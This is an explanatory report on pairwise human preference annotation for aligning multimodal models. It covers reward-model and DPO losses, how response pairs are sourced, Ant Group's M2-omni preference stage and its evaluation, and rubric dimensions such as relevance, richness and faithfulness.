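# Human pairwise preference annotation for aligning multimodal models: rubrics, annotators and response sources

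## What a preference pair is and what a model learns from it

In pairwise preference annotation, a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Developers then train a model on many thousands of these picks. The technique became well known through text-only chatbots. Developers now also use it for multimodal models, which are language models that take images, video or audio as well as text, and sometimes produce them.

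Multimodal models differ considerably in their inputs and outputs. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists more than forty of them. Qwen3-VL takes text, images and video and answers only in text. Qwen3-Omni also takes audio and can answer in speech. Emu3.5 takes text, images and video and can produce all three. In many of these models, a separate network called the encoder turns a picture or a sound into a series of vectors, and the language model processes those vectors alongside the words of the question, so in preference training the picture is part of the prompt.

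### The order of training

Training usually has three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text, captioned images, documents, video and transcribed speech. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives a text-only example in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, revised in September 2026. He fed the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a version of the Llama model that had only been pre-trained. It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a string of dated web-page fragments. A model that had also been through the later stages gave Bush's name and his two terms, then stopped.

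The second stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, again token by token. Preference training starts from the fine-tuned model and works on whole responses, making the model more likely to write one response and less likely to write another. An and colleagues describe preference data as calibration of behaviour, which does little to extend the kinds of input a model can handle. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but preference training is still used for qualities that can't be checked automatically. In *M2-omni*, Guo, Song and colleagues (2025) followed the three-stage order for a model that handles text, images, video and audio. They added the preference stage because the fine-tuned model's answers were often too short, awkward, irrelevant,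 badly formatted or hallucinated (unsupported by the input).

### Why ask for a choice

Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write a good answer. For a request like "describe this photograph", writing one is slow, and two competent writers would produce quite different descriptions. Picking the better of two finished descriptions is faster, and people can often do it even if they couldn't write either one.

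*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this argument for simulated robots, not language models. The robots had to learn things that people can recognize but cannot easily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a machine with a very unhuman body. People with no special expertise watched two video clips, each a second or two long, and said which was better. Each choice typically took three to five seconds, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the new behaviours. The team chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found them easier to give in some domains. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), which concerns language models, explains that annotators often cannot tell how to put a number on success, even when the scale has only a few steps.

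Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the approach to general-purpose assistants. Their InstructGPT models handled only text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for a supervised stage, which used roughly 13,000 prompts, and ranked model-written responses for a second stage, which used roughly 33,000. Training on the example answers improved the model, and training on the rankings improved it further. The contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

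Cost is not the only attraction. An example answer shows a model what to write, while a comparison also shows it something to avoid.

### The preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, usually written x, y⁺ and y⁻. For models that read images, *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) defines x as the image and the text of the question.

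Suppose the image shows two dogs on a beach and the question is what the dogs are doing. One response states in one sentence that two dogs are running along the water. The other is longer and better organized, but it mentions a third dog that is not in the image. The annotator picks the short one. The data set then contains the image, the question, the short response marked "chosen" and the long one marked "rejected", and often nothing else.

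To learn from such records, developers need a rule that connects picks to quality. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of responses A and B, which are hidden scores for how good annotators consider each response, and P is the probability that an annotator picks A. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any difference z between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

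The formula follows from a simpler one, in which each response has a positive strength p and A wins with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the response's score, and dividing the numerator and denominator by p(A) gives the logistic form. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

### The reward-model loss

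A reward model is a model that learns these scores from preference pairs. Developers typically take a language model, often the fine-tuned model itself, and add a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and a response. They train it by minimizing this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here r(x, y) is the score the reward model gives to response y for prompt x, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, and it grows when the rejected one scores higher. Minimizing L is standard maximum-likelihood estimation, since it finds the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable.

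| Score difference, chosen minus rejected | Probability of the annotator's pick | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people rarely make mistakes when the gap in quality is large. This is not quite true in practice, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer on every comparison.

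After training a reward model, developers have the language model write new responses, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. Without a constraint, the language model would drift towards text that the reward model scores too highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model that chooses actions, which here are tokens. A number β sets the size of the penalty.

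### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, rests on a short derivation. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to response y for prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the probability under the reference policy. For any reward r, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty has an exact form:

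π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, start from the reference policy and scale each response up or down according to its reward. Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also works in reverse:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Now the reward is a statement about how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, again averaged over all the pairs:

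L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss, but it defines the score differently. A response's score is now β times the increase in its log-probability relative to the reference policy. The quantity inside σ is the margin.

In the pair about the dogs, with β = 0.1, the model and its frozen copy are identical before the first update, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. After some training, the chosen response has gained 5 nats of log-probability and the rejected one has lost 5. A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, and a gain of 5 nats makes a response about 148 times as probable. Because a response's log-probability is the sum over its tokens, the same gain makes each token of a hundred-token response only about 5% more probable on average. The margin is now 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 × (−5) = 1, and the loss has fallen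 to 0.313.

The updates from this pair shrink as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of each update is proportional to a weight, σ(−margin), which was 0.5 at the start and is now 0.27. If the model had moved the wrong way, to a margin of −1, the weight would be 0.73. With β = 0.5, the same shift of 5 nats each way gives a margin of 5 and a loss of about 0.007, so the model would learn almost nothing more from this pair. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference policy before the loss flattens out.

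The loss can fall even when the model becomes less likely to write the chosen response. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the rejected one's falls by 15, the margin is still 1 and the loss is still 0.313. Lambert reports that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected one falling faster.

The training objective also has no term that compares a response with the image. The image enters only through x, which the probabilities depend on. If training makes the model more faithful to the image, that is because annotators chose the faithful responses and the model learned the pattern from their choices.

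DPO is simpler and takes less compute than reinforcement learning with a reward model, and Amirloo and colleagues found it the most widely used method for aligning multimodal models in 2024. For language models generally, Lambert cites several comparisons in which reinforcement learning performs slightly better. He says developers of leading models still use DPO and its relatives extensively because these methods let them try out new data quickly.

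### Two things called "reference model"

The frozen copy in the DPO formula is often called the "reference model", but some papers use that name for a second, usually stronger model that supplies one of the two responses in each pair. In this report, "reference policy" always means the frozen copy, and "outside model" means any other model that supplies responses.

During DPO training, the reference policy only assigns probabilities to existing responses. Developers can compute these probabilities once, before training, and store them. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the reference policy is normally the fine-tuned model. An outside model, by contrast, writes responses for annotators to judge, and its probabilities do not appear in the loss.

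The original description of DPO hardly distinguishes the model that wrote the responses from the reference policy, because Rafailov and colleagues assume that the fine-tuned model is both. When the model that produced an existing data set is unavailable, they suggest first training a model to imitate the chosen responses and using it as the reference policy, to reduce the mismatch. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses separate symbols for the policy that generated the data and the policy in the penalty, and states that the two can differ.

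A response is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it. In preference training, this usually includes responses from the fine-tuned version of the model that preference training started from. A response from any other source, such as an outside model or a person, is off-policy. Amirloo and colleagues observe that the responses in multimodal preference data typically come from one or more other models, which makes most of this data off-policy.

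### What one choice leaves out

A preference pair records which response an annotator preferred, but not why. The two descriptions of the beach differ in the number of dogs, in length and in layout, and the annotator may have cared only about the dogs. DPO still raises the relative probability of the whole chosen response, including its brevity and plain layout. The model can separate the qualities annotators care about from those that happen to accompany them only if it trains on many pairs, including enough in which the two don't occur together.

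A preference pair also doesn't record how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. The record is the same whether the annotator found that response slightly smoother or found the other one dangerous. DPO's update weight doesn't supply this information, because it depends on how the model currently orders the two responses. Some projects ask annotators for a graded answer, but Lambert says the most common practice is to reduce it to chosen and rejected before training. The text-only Llama 2 project was an exception. Its developers subtracted a margin m from the score difference in the reward-model loss, so that a clear preference required a wider gap than a slight one. If annotators had rated two responses 5 and 2, for example, m could be 3. The team dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements as they scaled up.

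The grades may still be useful. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper on reward models for language models, criticizes such margins as ad-hoc additions to a formula built for yes-or-no data. It models the graded answers directly and reports consistent gains across benchmarks. Its predictions of preference strength fall within one grade of the held-out label about 85% of the time. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* instead asks people how much they would pay for the better response. Neither approach has become standard, and most preference training still uses only which response was chosen.

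Finally, a preference pair doesn't record whether either response was good. If both descriptions had invented a third dog, the annotator would still have had to pick one, and a hallucinated description would have entered the data as "chosen". Training can't recover the missing information, because the loss stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point of their reward model themselves, by making the average score of the contractors' own example answers 0. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data, but neither option recorded that both clips were bad. To measure the absolute quality of InstructGPT's responses, Ouyang and colleagues separately asked for a rating from 1 to 7 and answers to a series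 of yes-or-no questions, including one about hallucination.

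## How the pairs are made: prompts, two responses and a human choice

Before an annotator can choose, developers need a prompt and two responses to it. Each response can come from the model they are training or from an outside model. The finished record usually doesn't show the source, which affects how much the two responses differ and what a model can learn from the difference.

### Four ways to get two responses

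The simplest way to get two responses is to give the same model the same prompt twice. A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so the two responses usually differ. LLaVA-RLHF, an early data set for models that read images and now mainly of historical interest, was made this way in 2023. As Amirloo and colleagues describe it, the photographs came from COCO, a standard collection, the questions came from an existing instruction data set, and LLaVA, the model family being trained, generated both responses. Crowdworkers picked the response that matched the image better and contained fewer hallucinations, which produced about 10,000 pairs. According to An and colleagues, the reward model also had factual information built into it, so it did not depend on the crowdworkers' choices alone.

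Developers can also pair their own model's response with one from a stronger model. For M2-omni, an Ant Group model that accepts text, images, video and audio, Guo and colleagues had people choose between a response from the fine-tuned model and one from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

A third option is to collect responses from many models. VLFeedback contains about 80,000 examples, built from the answers of twelve multimodal models, including GPT-4V and several versions of LLaVA, to image prompts from nine data sets. GPT-4V judged the responses instead of people. *MM-RLHF* (2025) used human annotators because it found that even GPT-4o was much worse than human experts at comparing responses.

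On public voting sites such as WildVision, any visitor can supply an image, ask a question about it and vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Because voters write their own prompts, they presumably want an answer. The site's operator decides which models compete, so developers who train on the votes will get responses that mostly come from models other than their own.

Some preference pairs, which Amirloo and colleagues call constructed, are made without a choice between finished responses. POVID took 17,000 existing answers about images as the chosen responses and used GPT-4V to insert mistakes into them, producing the rejected ones. Amirloo and colleagues' own method limits the model's access to the image while it writes the rejected response, so that it falls back on what its language training makes likely. They report that this method, which uses no annotators or outside models,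 gives results competitive with those from much larger data sets. Constructed pairs are cheap, and their makers have a good idea of what is wrong with the rejected response. But nobody has compared the two responses, and a fault that the procedure doesn't produce will never appear in the data.

### What the source changes

A made-up example shows what developers gain and lose by bringing in a stronger model. Suppose that, on a set of difficult images, the fine-tuned model gives a faithful description 20% of the time and an outside model does so 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent. The pairs then divide up like this:

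| Source of the two responses | Both faithful | Neither faithful | Exactly one faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, sampled twice | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Fine-tuned model and outside model | 16% | 16% | 68% |
| Two outside models of equal skill | 64% | 4% | 32% |

An annotator who cares about faithfulness can express that preference only on the pairs in the last column. When the developers sample the fine-tuned model twice, almost two thirds of the pairs contain two bad descriptions, and the annotator must still choose one. Pairing the fine-tuned model with the outside model cuts that share to 16% and more than doubles the share of pairs with a clear difference.

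However, the outside model produced the faithful description in 64 of those 68 percentage points, so an annotator who judged perfectly would pick it in 94% of the clear cases. Training could then reinforce other features of the outside model's responses instead of their accuracy, a problem known as source confounding. The pairs in which both responses come from the fine-tuned model don't have this problem.

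In practice, the two models' errors are correlated. A blurry photograph can mislead both, so pairs with exactly one faithful response are rarer than the table suggests. There is still a trade-off, because a larger gap in ability between the two sources means annotators see a real difference more often, but also makes the source a more reliable predictor of their choice.

Pairs from two outside models may be excellent examples of good and bad answers, but they don't necessarily contain the mistakes that the model in training tends to make. Pairs that include the model's own responses contain those mistakes at first. Amirloo and colleagues point out that even these pairs become outdated, because the data set stays fixed while training changes the model.

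### From a user's prompt to a human choice

M2-omni comes in two sizes, with roughly 9 billion and 72 billion parameters. Before preference training, Guo and colleagues put the model through three rounds of supervised fine-tuning, starting with text and images, then adding video, and finally adding audio and image generation.

Guo and colleagues drew their preference data from an in-house collection of multimodal prompts written by real users, including multi-turn conversations and questions about images, charts, mathematics and text recognition. LLaVA-RLHF took its prompts from an instruction data set. Real users ask vaguer questions, send worse pictures and follow up when they don't like the answer. Guo and colleagues do not break the prompts down by type of input, so it is unclear how many involved audio or video.

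The fine-tuned M2-omni and GPT-4o each answered every prompt. A human annotator then chose the better response, considering relevance, fluency, richness of content and "format rationality" (whether the layout suits the request).

Suppose a user sends a photograph of a restaurant bill and asks how to split it four ways. M2-omni gives only the correct amount. GPT-4o gives the same amount, but also lists the items, shows the division and mentions the service charge. An annotator could reasonably pick GPT-4o's response for its richness and layout, and DPO would then push M2-omni towards longer responses of that kind. If GPT-4o had misread the total, the annotator would presumably have picked M2-omni's response, and DPO would have pushed the model towards short answers instead. The overall effect of training depends on how often each case occurs.

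Guo and colleagues do not report GPT-4o's share of wins, the number of preference pairs or the number of annotators. They also don't say how often annotators agreed with each other, whether annotators knew which model had written which response, or which size of M2-omni supplied the responses. If both sizes trained on the same pairs, the "own" responses were off-policy for at least one of them.

GPT-4o's share of wins matters most for judging what the annotators contributed. Suppose GPT-4o won 950 of 1,000 pairs. A script that always chose GPT-4o's response would then have matched the annotators on all but 50 pairs. If GPT-4o had won 600, the script would have differed from them on 400. The first data set would be close to imitation of GPT-4o with some corrections, while the second would contain a good deal of information about what people liked.

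Hiding which model wrote each response matters for a similar reason, because annotators may judge a response more leniently if they know it comes from a famous model. Hiding the names only partly solves this, since someone who reads hundreds of responses may learn to recognize a model by its headings and phrasing.

### Training on the choices

Guo and colleagues did not use DPO alone. They added the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, with a weight of 0.3:

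L = L_DPO + 0.3 · L_instruction

L_instruction is the loss on example answers from the earlier fine-tuning data. The team included one such example for every preference pair, a ratio they say they chose by experiment.

The DPO loss can fall even while both responses become less likely. The instruction loss falls only when the model gives the example answer a higher probability, so it helps keep the model from forgetting how to answer the prompts it had already learned. It doesn't directly prevent the chosen responses from becoming less likely, because it applies to different examples.

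The extra examples also covered types of input that the preference data may have lacked. Guo and colleagues sampled them from every type of input in the final round of supervised fine-tuning, which had used about 17.2 million image-text examples, 2.2 million video examples, 25.4 million audio-text pairs and 7.5 million spoken questions about images or videos. The preference pairs could therefore focus on conversation while the instruction examples maintained skills such as speech recognition.

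Guo and colleagues also used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) as a safeguard, applying it to 5% of the language model's weights. LoRA keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose output is added to theirs. This saves memory and tends to limit how much the model can change. The instruction loss and DPO's reference policy also restrained this stage, which was mainly meant to improve how the model answered.

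### The scores before and after

To measure the effect, Guo and colleagues collected nearly 300 samples from real users' multi-turn conversations. GPT-4o drafted a reference answer for each sample, following the same four rubric dimensions, and human annotators corrected the drafts. GPT-4o then compared each model's responses with the reference answers and scored every dimension from 1 to 5. A score of 3 means the response has a few obvious problems, and 5 means it is almost perfect. Guo and colleagues call richness of content "informativeness" here.

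| Dimension | 9B before | 9B after | Change | 72B before | 72B after | Change | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.556 | 4.893 | +0.337 | 4.942 | 4.946 | +0.004 | 5.000 |
| Fluency | 4.036 | 4.735 | +0.699 | 4.689 | 4.875 | +0.186 | 4.878 |
| Informativeness | 2.742 | 4.118 | +1.376 | 3.267 | 3.961 | +0.694 | 3.854 |
| Format rationality | 3.573 | 4.644 | +1.071 | 4.265 | 4.615 | +0.350 | 4.831 |
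| Average as printed | 3.726 | 4.598 | +0.872 | 4.351 | 4.598 | +0.247 | 4.640 |

The 72B model's four scores before preference training average 4.291, but the printed average is 4.351, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong. The error can't be in the relevance score alone, because raising it enough to match the printed average would put it above 5. If the four scores are right, the 72B model improved by about 7.2%, not the 5.7% that Guo and colleagues report. The 9B model's reported gain of 23.4% is consistent with its scores.

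Informativeness rose most in both models. Together with format, it accounts for about 70% of the 9B model's total gain and 85% of the 72B model's. Relevance barely changed in the 72B model, but at 4.942 it had almost no room to improve, so we can't tell from this test whether preference training would affect relevance on harder prompts.

The two models also have the same user-experience score, 4.598, although one is eight times as large as the other. Guo and colleagues report that the 72B model averages 75.1 and the 9B model 69.7 on OpenCompass, a group of eight benchmarks for models that read images, including tests of mathematics, expert knowledge and reading text in images. The larger model is evidently more capable, but the user-experience scores no longer reflect this. They seem to measure how well a model presents an answer more than whether it can work the answer out.

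Preference training lowered the OpenCompass average slightly, by 0.3 for the 9B model and 0.2 for the 72B. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that combining DPO with instruction tuning preserved the models' other abilities. That is a fair reading for images, but they show no run without the instruction loss, so its contribution is unknown. They also give no before-and-after results for audio or video. The team added the preference stage partly to reduce hallucination, but these results don't show whether it became less common, because only one of the eight OpenCompass benchmarks tests for it and the published change is for the average.

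### How much the result shows

The improvement is too large to be explained by which 300 conversations the team picked. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1 point and the two sets of scores were independent, the difference between two averages over 300 samples would have a standard error of about 0.08. The 9B model gained 0.87 points and the 72B model between 0.25 and 0.31. The responses did change, and GPT-4o consistently scored the new ones higher.

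It is less clear whether people would also score them higher. GPT-4o wrote one response in every training pair, drafted the reference answers and graded the results, all under the same rubric the annotators had used to choose the pairs. Guo and colleagues had also used OpenAI models earlier, where the instruction data was thin, with GPT-4 suggesting topics and GPT-4V writing questions and answers about images. A model that only became more like GPT-4o would probably do well on such a test, whether or not its users noticed an improvement.

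The scores fit that explanation fairly well. Before preference training, the 9B model trailed GPT-4o by 0.44 on relevance, 0.84 on fluency, 1.11 on informativeness and 1.26 on format. With preference training, it improved least on relevance, where the gap was smallest, and most on informativeness and format, where the gaps were largest. The 72B model shows the same pattern. If the annotators judged roughly as GPT-4o does, they would have picked GPT-4o's response in most pairs, usually for its content or layout.

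The exception is informativeness, on which both M2-omni models scored higher than GPT-4o (4.118 and 3.961 against 3.854), so they didn't just converge on their outside model. This can happen because training favours more detail if the chosen response is usually the more detailed one, and the DPO loss doesn't cap detail at the level of the chosen responses. The models may have become more useful than GPT-4o in this respect, or merely more long-winded. Guo and colleagues don't report response lengths, which would help to distinguish the two.

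GPT-4o gave its own answers the highest average score in the comparison, but on informativeness it scored them below those of both newly trained M2-omni models and of InternVL2-26B, another multimodal model, which got 4.15. This exception is also evidence against simple favouritism, though an AI judge can still be biased towards a style without always preferring its own answers.

People corrected the reference answers, which should have removed many of GPT-4o's factual errors, though a corrected draft often keeps the structure and level of detail of the original. Guo and colleagues also say that human annotations on selected cases confirmed the improvement, but they don't say how many cases there were, how they selected them or how often the annotators disagreed with GPT-4o. Without those details, the human check adds little evidence beyond the scores.

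A stronger test would show new annotators the responses from before and after preference training, unlabeled and in random order, and ask which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues used similar human comparisons for the text-only InstructGPT. Two more training runs would help separate the causes of the gain. Fine-tuning M2-omni directly on GPT-4o's responses to the same prompts would show how much of the gain comes from imitation. Applying DPO with GPT-4o's response always marked as chosen would show what the human choices added. Guo and colleagues report neither run, and their ablation studies, which test parts of a method separately, cover only the earlier training stages.

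The M2-omni results are good evidence that a modest preference stage can make a multimodal model's answers fuller and better organized, at least according to an AI judge, with little loss on image benchmarks. They are only weak evidence that human choices between the model's responses and GPT-4o's caused the improvement.

### Ant Group's later models

*Ming-Omni* (Gong, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes Ant Group's successor to M2-omni, which takes text, images, audio and video. The paper says the model's alignment stage follows M2-omni's, but the preference data came from a different process. The team started with user conversations from apps, search queries from websites and existing instruction data. Many of the conversations and queries contained only text, so the team used search engines to find images for them. Multimodal models then wrote specialized questions and answers about the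 material. Other models and skilled human annotators assessed the quality of the results, and the team sorted them into positive and negative examples covering 41 subcategories.

This process is easier to scale, since the developers don't have to wait for users to send suitable pictures. But the prompts are further from what users asked, because a search engine matched the image to the text and a model wrote the question. People and AI judges share the judging, but Gong and colleagues do not say how they divided the work. They also do not say whether Ming-Omni wrote any of the answers, so readers can't tell whether any of the pairs were on-policy.

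Gong and colleagues' test set is larger than M2-omni's, with 1,025 samples reviewed by human annotators, and it adds a fifth dimension, correctness. Ming-Lite-Omni, a light version of their model, averaged 4.296, against 4.274 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It scored higher on correctness (3.856 to 3.741) and lower on richness (3.498 to 3.828). Both models scored well above 4 on relevance, fluency and format, leaving obvious room to improve only on correctness and richness, which suggests that correctness was worth adding. Gong and colleagues don't identify who or what assigned the scores. They also give no results from before the preference stage, so the comparison doesn't show what the preference data contributed.

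By the time of *Ming-Flash-Omni* (2025; March 2026 version), Ant Group's team no longer listed a DPO stage for the part of the model that understands text, images, audio and video. It used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. All of the responses are therefore on-policy, or very nearly so. The scores came from fixed rules, other models and checklists, depending on the task. Human choices may still have played a part, because developers often train reward models on preference pairs, but the team doesn't explain how it built the scoring models.

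The team kept one part of the M2-omni procedure, in which humans help produce reference answers and an AI judge scores responses against them. To test conversations about streaming video, the team selected 380 videos and had a leading proprietary model write the first annotations. Ten people revised these, producing 2,200 questions with answers. A proprietary model (GPT-4o is the example given) then scored responses against those answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, relevance, naturalness and proactivity.

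## What annotators are asked to judge: relevance, fluency, richness, format and faithfulness

Annotators weighed four rubric dimensions, including relevance and fluency, before choosing between M2-omni's response and GPT-4o's. Guo and colleagues developed these dimensions because they thought common benchmarks for models that read images, such as MMBench and MMMU, did not match what users experience in a conversation. They define the dimensions only when describing their evaluation, where they refer to "content richness" as "informativeness".

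The scheme was inspired by SuperCLUE-V, a Chinese benchmark for models that process images, but Guo and colleagues don't say which parts they borrowed. A later SuperCLUE report on vision-language models, from December 2025, covered basic cognition, visual reasoning and visual application, according to SenseTime (2026), whose model ranked first among the Chinese entries. Unlike those categories of model ability, M2-omni's four dimensions describe qualities of a single response.

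### The four definitions

Guo and colleagues define relevance as how well a response aligns with both the prompt and the multimodal inputs. The criterion closest to it is faithfulness, which is how well a response agrees with what the image, video or audio contains. Suppose a user photographs a menu and asks what the soup costs. A correct description of the restaurant's wallpaper would be faithful but irrelevant. A price that isn't on the menu would be on topic but unfaithful. It would still count as relevant if "aligns with the inputs" only means being about the picture, but not if it also means being true of the picture. Guo and colleagues hoped that preference training would reduce hallucination, but they didn't give hallucination a separate dimension, so the rubric clearly covers it only if annotators read "relevance" in the stricter sense.

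Fluency covers naturalness, smoothness, clarity, comprehensibility and how human the response sounds. Format rationality is the model's ability to adapt its layout to the type of prompt and present results in a clear structure. Fluency is mostly about the sentences and format about their arrangement, so a recipe presented as one well-written paragraph is fluent but badly formatted. The two definitions overlap on clarity, so an annotator who finds a response hard to follow could mark it down for either. Because format rationality depends on the prompt, a plain sentence can be the ideal format for a simple question, and a response with more headings doesn't automatically deserve a higher score.

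Informativeness is the extent to which a response provides relevant information, knowledge and analytical reasoning that make it more useful, detailed, deep and innovative. It is easy to confuse with length, because an annotator can see length at a glance but has to work to check whether every detail is relevant. For example, repeating a point makes a response longer without making it more informative, while a well-chosen number can add information in a few words.

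The definition of informativeness does not penalize excess. Other developers have been more careful. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model that takes text, images and audio. Its preference data contained only text, and an AI judge scored the responses. The judge's instructions for helpfulness included checking that the response was concise and free of repetition.

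### A short correct answer against a long wrong one

Suppose a photograph shows a workbench with a hammer, a handsaw and a tape measure, and the user asks which tools are on the bench. One short response names the three tools in a sentence. A longer one has a heading and a bulleted list, with a line on what each tool is for. It also lists a cordless drill, which isn't in the photograph.

The scores below are invented, on the 1-to-5 scale that Guo and colleagues used in their evaluation.

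| Dimension | Short response | Long response, loose relevance | Long response, strict relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Fluency | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Richness | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Format | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 19 | 16 |

An annotator who reads relevance loosely would choose the long response, 19 to 17, while one who reads it strictly would choose the short response, 17 to 16. Both have followed the rubric and seen that there is no drill. If a project employs both kinds of annotator, their disagreement will look like carelessness or a difference in taste, when it comes from the ambiguity of the word "relevance".

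Under the strict reading, the correct response wins only narrowly. If the annotator had given the long response 5 for richness, the totals would be equal. That score would arguably be a mistake, because the definition of informativeness refers to relevant information, and an explanation of what the missing drill is for isn't information about this bench. But an annotator who judges richness by overall impression may not discount that explanation.

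If faithfulness is instead a fifth dimension, on which the short response gets 5 and the long one 2, and relevance again means only "on topic", the totals are 22 and 21. The short response still wins by one point, as it did under the strict reading, but now every annotator has to consider the drill, whatever they think "relevance" means. If the developers keep the individual scores, they can also see that the long response was on topic but wrong, whereas a single relevance score of 2 wouldn't distinguish it from an off-topic response about the wallpaper.

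If faithfulness were added without redefining relevance, annotators who still read relevance strictly would deduct points for the drill twice, and the long response would fall to 18. Even with faithfulness added, enough richness and formatting can still outweigh an invented object. Guo and colleagues weighted the four dimensions equally when they averaged scores in their evaluation, but they don't say how annotators weighed them when choosing between two responses.

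The evaluation of Ming-Omni, Ant Group's next model, included a separate correctness score. Xu and colleagues went further for Apertus 1.5 and had their AI judge score truthfulness and honesty separately. A response can fail on truthfulness by contradicting known facts, the instructions or context, or itself, all of which count as hallucination. If a photograph were part of the context, the drill would be an example of the second kind.

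Honesty is how well a response's confidence matches its accuracy. A confident and entirely wrong answer gets 1, "I don't know" gets 3, and a correct, confident answer gets 5. M2-omni's rubric has no obvious criterion for honesty. If a street sign in a photograph is too blurred to read, a response that says so is faithful, but it will probably score lower on richness than one that guesses a name. This happens often with images and recordings, because they can be too unclear to support an answer.

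### Shared dimensions, special dimensions and written criteria

M2-omni's annotators used one list for every kind of prompt. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Align Anything*, divided their list in two. Their data set covers eight combinations of text, images, audio and video, with responses from 27 models. People and AI models both took part in the annotation. Three dimensions apply to every combination:

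- Prompt adherence is consistency with the prompt, including accurate treatment of the elements it specifies.
- Rule conformity is agreement with the logical, physical or scientific principles that apply to the scene or topic.
- Information richness is thoroughness and detail in addressing the request.

Other dimensions apply only to particular kinds of material. Each response gets a score from 0 to 3 on each dimension, with a written rationale.

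Prompt adherence and information richness closely resemble M2-omni's relevance and richness. Rule conformity is new, and it differs from faithfulness, although the two are easy to confuse. The long description of the workbench is unfaithful but conforms to the rules, because a cordless drill breaks no law of physics. A faithful description can also seem to violate the rules, as it would if a photograph showed a trick in which a spoon appears to float. Whether prompt adherence covers the drill depends on whether the photograph counts as part of the prompt. M2-omni's "relevance" has the same ambiguity.

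A fixed list also assumes that the same qualities matter to every user. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption in its test for reward models. Each item contains a prompt, two responses, a criterion in ordinary language and a human verdict under that criterion. For the workbench, one criterion might be "name only what is visible" and another "explain the tools to a beginner". The short response wins under the first, but the long one might win under the second despite the drill. These verdicts don't contradict each other because they apply different criteria.

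The test has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks. In four tasks, the response is text, and the prompt is text alone or text with an image, a video or an audio clip. In the other five, the response is an image, an edited image, a video, an audio clip or a 3D object. Three doctoral students in computer science wrote several criteria for each prompt, and then all three judged each pair independently, with ties allowed.

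Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the instances because the criteria were invalid, then another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. If the second figure is a share of what remained, about 65% of the original instances survived. The first figure is a reason for caution about the method, because the annotators were highly educated and had detailed guidelines, yet almost a quarter of the instances had unusable criteria. Removing instances with conflicting preferences makes the test cleaner, but it also favours criteria on which three people with similar training happen to agree.

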